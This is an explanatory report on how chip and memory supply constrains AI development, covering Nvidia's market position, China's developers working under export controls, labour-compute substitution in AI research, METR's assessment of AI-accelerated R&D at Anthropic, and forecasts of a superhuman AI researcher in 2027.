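An agent that writes software also has to run it, search through files and call other programs, and ordinary processors (CPUs) do most of that work. TrendForce predicted in *Global AI Server Shipments Forecast to Grow Over 28% YoY in 2026* (2026) that total server shipments would rise 12.8% in 2026, with Google and Microsoft buying more general-purpose machines for inference. Lee (2026) reported in *AI shift to inference boosts CPU server demand across the supply chain* that by July the shift to inference was raising demand for CPU servers across the supply chain.

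Agents' caches also spill from HBM into DRAM. In one test, Quilici and colleagues ran 196 agent sessions at once on a B200 system. About 73% of the input was already in the HBM cache and nearly 20% was in DRAM. They recommend having 1.5 to 3 times as much DRAM for caches as HBM. At three times as much, making the DRAM takes 50% to 100% as much factory capacity as making the HBM. Moving caches to DRAM lets each GPU do more work but adds to the demand on the same memory makers.

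Stratechery expects agents to ease the shortage of advanced chips eventually. An agent that works overnight can wait for slower memory, so its operator could use cheaper DRAM and processors from older factories. This would broaden the supply considerably, but it depends on people leaving agents to work alone, and DRAM is no longer cheap. OpenAI points out that delays add up over an agent's many steps, and an operator with slower chips needs more of them to finish the same number of tasks in a day.

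### Will Nvidia keep its lead?

夏 reports that Nvidia still had about 90% of the market for AI chips in August 2026. Custom chips have a larger share of AI servers than this implies. In January, TrendForce forecast that they would be in 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026 and GPUs, including AMD's, in 69.7%, according to Circuits Assembly. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) lowered the forecast for custom chips slightly in April because Meta's chip was late.

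The figures are consistent if the 90% is a share of sales revenue. For example, if 70% of chips were GPUs at $30,000 each and 28% were custom chips at $10,000 each, GPUs would account for 88% of spending on the two.

Custom chips are gaining share slowly. In December 2025, Lee and Kuo reported a forecast that shipments of custom-chip servers would grow 64% in 2026, compared with 44% for GPU servers. Those rates would raise the custom share only from 25% to about 28%. According to EMSNow's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026*, Google is the only large cloud company that installs more custom-chip servers than GPU servers, and GPU servers make up nearly 60% of Amazon's new AI servers.

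Nvidia's software helps explain why buyers stay. Programmers have spent two decades building on CUDA, Nvidia's set of tools and ready-made code, and new open-weight models usually run well on its chips from the day of release. Quilici and colleagues show how much software can matter. When they ran the model GLM 5.3 with the open-source serving program SGLang at 150 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's chips delivered up to five times as many tokens per dollar as AMD's. AMD's tokens would have cost more even if the chips had been free, because the operator still has to pay for buildings and power. With AMD's own serving program, the same AMD chips beat Nvidia's GB300 over part of the range of speeds, but most AI labs don't use that program because it lacks features they need.

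The largest developers can overcome this obstacle more easily because they serve only a few models and can write their own software. AI is reducing the work of writing it. OpenAI says its coding models helped engineers get three unfamiliar open-weight models running well on Jalapeño within two months. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* calls AI coding agents and the shift to inference the first credible threats to CUDA.

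For now, Nvidia's hold on supply may protect it more than its software does. It reserved advanced capacity at TSMC and large amounts of HBM early, and has kept adding to its commitments. A cloud company that prefers TPUs may still buy GPUs because they are what it can get. In June 2026, Chen reported in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* that Nvidia's dominance was spreading further from training into inference. OpenAI says it will keep deploying Nvidia's chips widely for both training and inference.

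Rivals can reduce Nvidia's prices before they take many of its customers. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* describes a SemiAnalysis analysis in which OpenAI got a 30% discount from Nvidia because it could buy TPUs instead. If the parts shortage eased and every buyer could demand the same discount, Nvidia could afford to give it. A $30,000 chip that costs $7,500 to make would still earn a 64% margin at $21,000.

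## Does a shortage of chips slow the development of AI?

A shortage of chips probably slows AI development, because labs with more compute could test more ideas and train larger models, but how much it does so is far less certain. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with far fewer chips. Anthropic's models seem to have improved about twice as fast in the past year as before, and METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute was the cause. But the leading labs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, and they can't do that indefinitely.

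### How long the labs can outgrow the supply

OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI illustrated what would happen if two labs with a 20% share quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled. Their share would grow by a third each year:

- share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two labs' share of the world's AI chips would reach 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI gives the five-year figure as about 80%. After 5.6 years the two labs would be using every AI chip in the world, and their compute could then grow only as fast as chipmakers added to the total.

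Small changes in the growth rates bring that date much closer. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year of data, the two labs would need all of it in 3.7 years. The five leading American labs together used 38% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute each year, they would need all of it in 3.4 years, even if the world's total tripled each year.

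OpenAI plans to grow slightly more slowly. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts would mean 2.5-fold growth a year. With chips doing about 35% more computing per watt each year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

Once the labs have used up their room to grow, the industry's total computing capacity would have to grow fourfold a year for them to keep up their pace. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, or about 9% of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

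Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop, however, because the stock of chips keeps growing even if spending stops rising. Suppose the world's compute tripled in the past year to 100 units, 67 of them newly bought. If the world spends the same amount each year on chips that are 30% more cost-effective than the year before, and retires none, it will have about 187 units after one year, 299 after two and 446 after three. Compute would more than quadruple in three years, but if it had kept tripling every year, it would have grown 27-fold. Labs can also train new models and test new methods on the chips they already have.

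Slower growth in compute could still slow progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) wrote in February that they expected progress to slow because training compute and the number of researchers would grow more slowly. This prediction excludes any help from AI in doing the research.

### Customers and researchers compete for the same chips

A lab can run short of chips for research long before it stops being able to grow. The number of chips it has barely changes from week to week, so using more of them to serve customers leaves fewer for experiments. Over a longer period, though, customers pay for the research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned more than $5 for every dollar of compute it used to serve customers. If it had moved many of the chips serving customers to research, it would have had less money for new ones.

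That argument works only if the lab can spend the money on more chips. Suppose a lab has 100 chips and uses half to serve customers and half for research, and customers then want 20% more. If the lab can rent ten chips, the researchers keep their 50. If nobody has chips to rent, the lab must either turn customers away or leave its researchers with 40. In a shortage, growing sales can therefore take chips from research instead of helping it.

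Labs seldom say how long a lack of chips delayed a particular model, but GPT-4.5 is one clear case. When OpenAI released it in February 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company was "out of GPUs" and that customers on the cheaper paid plan would have to wait for tens of thousands more to arrive. They waited about a week. OpenAI's finance chief later said that the company was leaving some projects undone for lack of compute, which is a more serious effect but harder to measure.

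In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100 equivalents, half of what SpaceX's own lab had been using at the end of 2025. The rent, which also covers part of Colossus 2, is up to $15 billion a year, and SpaceX presumably valued it more than the research it could have done with those chips. By late November, SpaceX was looking for more chips so that it could use more of Colossus 2 for training.

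These cases are good evidence that compute affects what labs work on, but they don't show how much sooner a better model would have arrived with more chips. Executives also have a reason to blame a shortage, since doing so makes their products sound popular and helps them raise money. Regular figures on how labs allocate their compute would be more useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish these, which would let outsiders see whether research gets less compute when sales rise.

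### What China's developers have done with fewer chips

China is the closest thing to a test of this question, because American export controls have restricted its chip supply since 2022. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest data centers. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient.

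Despite this, Chinese models aren't far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3.

That is surprising given how much less the two companies spent than OpenAI. Denain and Wu found that over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai $216 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. At OpenAI's growth rate of fourfold a year, a lab's compute takes 2.6 years to grow 35-fold and 2.3 years to grow 23-fold. If R&D compute alone determined how good a model was, both companies should have been more than two years behind OpenAI.

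The comparison is rough, because Kimi comes from a different company and the spending figures are from 2024 and 2025. But the difference between two years and three months is so large that Chinese developers must be making up for most of their chip shortage in some other way.

Part of the explanation is that followers can skip many of the leaders' experiments. Denain and Wu point out that followers can read the leaders' papers, hear rumours, study how a released model behaves, or simply learn that something is possible.

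Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If each contained 1,000 tokens of output, that would be 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a training set of 15 trillion. Distillation at this scale hardly reduces the computation needed for pretraining. It probably saves more computation in post-training, because the follower gets examples of good reasoning without finding them through its own experiments and reinforcement learning.

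Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said that Washington saw it as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese models rely indirectly on the American chips used to create the models they learn from. Their success would then be poor evidence that anyone could make the same progress if chips were scarce everywhere.

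Chinese developers have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries, so they had access to more computing capacity than the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these rented chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the time needed for a release is inversely proportional to the available compute, that would mean Moonshot gets about half of its compute from rented chips. This forecast is untested, but it is the most direct estimate from any developer of how losing chips would affect its progress.

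Chinese chips can replace some of the computing capacity that developers lose. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running requests on Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips for training, which is harder to move to Huawei's hardware. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's.

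The three-month figure may also understate how far behind Chinese developers are. It covers only models that people can use, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's next internal model is well ahead of GPT-6.2 on pretraining loss. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in October 2026. But having plenty of chips isn't enough to keep up. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leaders, although Amazon owns far more compute than Moonshot can use.

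China's experience is good evidence that a chip shortage in one country needn't leave its developers years behind. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a worldwide shortage, because the lag measures how far followers are behind leaders. That lag could stay at three months even if a lack of chips slowed both groups.

### Can better software replace chips?

Better methods let a developer get the same performance from less compute. Researchers often combine the two in a single quantity:

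- effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

If methods become twice as efficient, a lab can reach the same effective compute with half the chips. In this sense software and chips are substitutes, meaning that more of one can make up for less of the other.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much training efficiency improved between 2019 and 2025. They combined published model recipes with public training datasets, using one of each from every year, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer datasets made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. This is a large gain, but smaller than the growth in the world's compute over the same period.

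These experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP each, about a hundred-millionth of what GPT-6 Astra took. They left out reinforcement learning and anything the labs had kept secret, so progress at the leading labs could have been much faster.

The size of experiments matters because some methods help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab without enough chips for the larger run would miss most of the gain, and might discard the idea after testing it at a small scale. For such methods, chips and software are complements, meaning that each is more useful when the lab has more of the other.

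Some of the software progress that AI companies measure may come from larger training runs rather than better methods, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks this would slow software progress only slightly. Companies probably measure their methods every few months, and training runs don't get much larger in that time, so most of the measured progress should come from the methods themselves. Davidson has no company data to confirm this and asks the companies to publish some.

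### Can AI researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Labs need research labour, from people or AI, to come up with ideas for better methods, and they need chips to test those ideas. If AI does more and more of the research, labour could become plentiful while chips for experiments remain scarce. How much research would then speed up depends on how well labour can substitute for chips.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A common formula, with equal weight on labour and compute, is:

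- research output = (½ × labour^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r)

The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − r). Above one, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Below one, they are complements, and output stops rising after a certain point however much labour the lab adds. At exactly one, the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute. The table starts from one unit of each:

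| Elasticity | Output with 10× labour | Output with 100× labour | Extra gain from doubling compute, after 10× labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 21% |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 83% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the lab's output, because they would spend their time waiting for chips. Doubling compute after adding them would double output again, whereas doubling it beforehand would have raised output by only a third.

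The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute were substitutes in the version of their model that counted all research compute alike, but complements in the version that accounted for the increasing compute needed for experiments on models close in size to the leading ones.

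Both versions are reasonable. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, where choosing experiments well can save a lot of chips. But if an idea has to work in a model as large as GPT-6, testing it takes more chips with every generation. The estimates also rest on little data, from only four labs, and they cover a much smaller range of labour than the one at issue now, because AI did hardly any of the research before 2025.

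### METR's evidence from Anthropic

Newer evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which credited AI with about 80% of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information and let it publish its main conclusions. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR compared the year to October 2026 with the previous twelve months, using an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

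Doubling the pace of progress takes a far larger increase in research labour. Cotra's argument has three steps.

- Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from larger training runs. Suppose each contributed one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute, methods must contribute three units, so their progress has to triple. If methods contributed two thirds of progress to begin with, it has to rise 2.5-fold. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
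- Labour is only half of what produces better methods, if experiments matter equally. With an elasticity of one, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold.
- As researchers find the easy improvements, the remaining ones take more work. After several months of faster progress, Cotra guesses that labour must be about ten times as productive as it would be without AI.

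Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's result. Such self-reports are unreliable, though, and Cotra's result depends on the assumed elasticity of substitution between labour and computing capacity. If the two have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.5, adding labour alone could at most double the rate at which a lab improves its methods.

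Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore thinks the finding rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. On those views, faster growth in labour makes little difference unless compute grows faster too. Davidson adds that a bottleneck could still appear later, and always considered that more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

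Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. A lab whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

- software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour and R&D compute grew in proportion, labour would account for 55% of the growth. Multiplying that by METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share was less than half. Tadepalli says the result doesn't depend on this formula.

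Anthropic's accounts give this argument some support. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and it spent more than that in the first half of 2026, so the annual rate at least doubled. But R&D compute can explain why progress sped up only if it grew faster than before. Anthropic's total spending on compute had already been growing about fourfold a year since 2023, so the increase may have only continued that trend.

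The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI researchers with that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their acceleration could be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, a year later. If so, there is less reason to think that software progress can continue without more chips, because post-training gets expensive once a lab has scaled it up.

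It is hard to choose between these explanations because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for crediting AI. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. The finding that progress roughly doubled is easier to check than its cause, since nostalgebraist also saw the change in the public version of the index.

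### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times faster after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year compared with about 0.022 a year before. They used 13 models, tested on a sample of the company's own code that the models hadn't seen.

More chips alone could hardly have caused a sevenfold acceleration in AI progress. Under the 2020 scaling law, a small fall in loss is proportional to the increase in the logarithm of compute. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and was the only cause of progress, making progress seven times faster would require compute to grow by a factor of 4^7, or about 16,000, each year.

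However, the earlier trend may have been unusually slow. Suppose that before 2026, larger training runs and better methods together were worth only a 1.3-fold increase in compute each year. Progress seven times as fast would be worth 1.3^7, or about a sixfold increase each year, which a lab could achieve by enlarging its training runs and improving its methods at the same time. This fits gw's explanation that OpenAI was using spare chips to catch up on pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model released around the turning point as the result of two years of research. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between that model and the one behind GPT-6.2, while the largest training runs take three or four months.

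If gw is right, part of the acceleration came from spare chips, which OpenAI can use only once. Afterwards, pretraining would again depend on new chips and new methods. If better methods were the main cause, the faster pace could last longer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI may help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

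The data have weaknesses too. OpenAI says the sample of code was small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the comparison.

A lot of progress also doesn't show up in loss. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Pachocki has proposed that labs agree on limits to pretraining loss to pace AI development. Anthropic replied that such limits would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning and to spend the time finding better training methods. A shortage of chips for large pretraining runs could have the same effect, so it might change how labs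 make progress more than it slows them down.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. This figure follows from crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

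They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. Their methods give a range of dates:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
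| Extending the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of R&D tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods aren't independent, because they all rely on information from one company. The earliest date also moves back if the model has to match a second estimate, that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May.

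Extending a trend assumes that its causes will continue, including growth in compute. That assumption is fairly safe for 2027 because the leading labs can still take chips from other users. In Epoch AI's illustration, they can keep doing so until about 2029 or later. The forecast therefore doesn't require chip production to speed up. It would be more likely to be wrong if the labs' compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's supply grew more slowly than Epoch AI assumed, or if automation reached the point where more ideas were no use without more experiments.

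Davidson is less confident than Lifland and colleagues for this last reason. Davidson thinks full automation of AI research would probably make progress two to three times as fast, but whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips is still open. For much the same reason, Dean expected experiments to become a leading lab's largest use of compute in late 2027.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the current effect of a shortage. A lab with 20% less R&D compute than it wanted would improve its methods about 10% more slowly, and a lab with twice as much would improve them about 37% faster. This estimate excludes the direct effect of smaller training runs. If labour and compute are complements, the slowdown will grow as AI takes over more of the research. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of R&D compute strengthens the case for regulations that restrict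 it. A shortage also restricts R&D compute, but less evenly, because the richest labs can outbid the rest.
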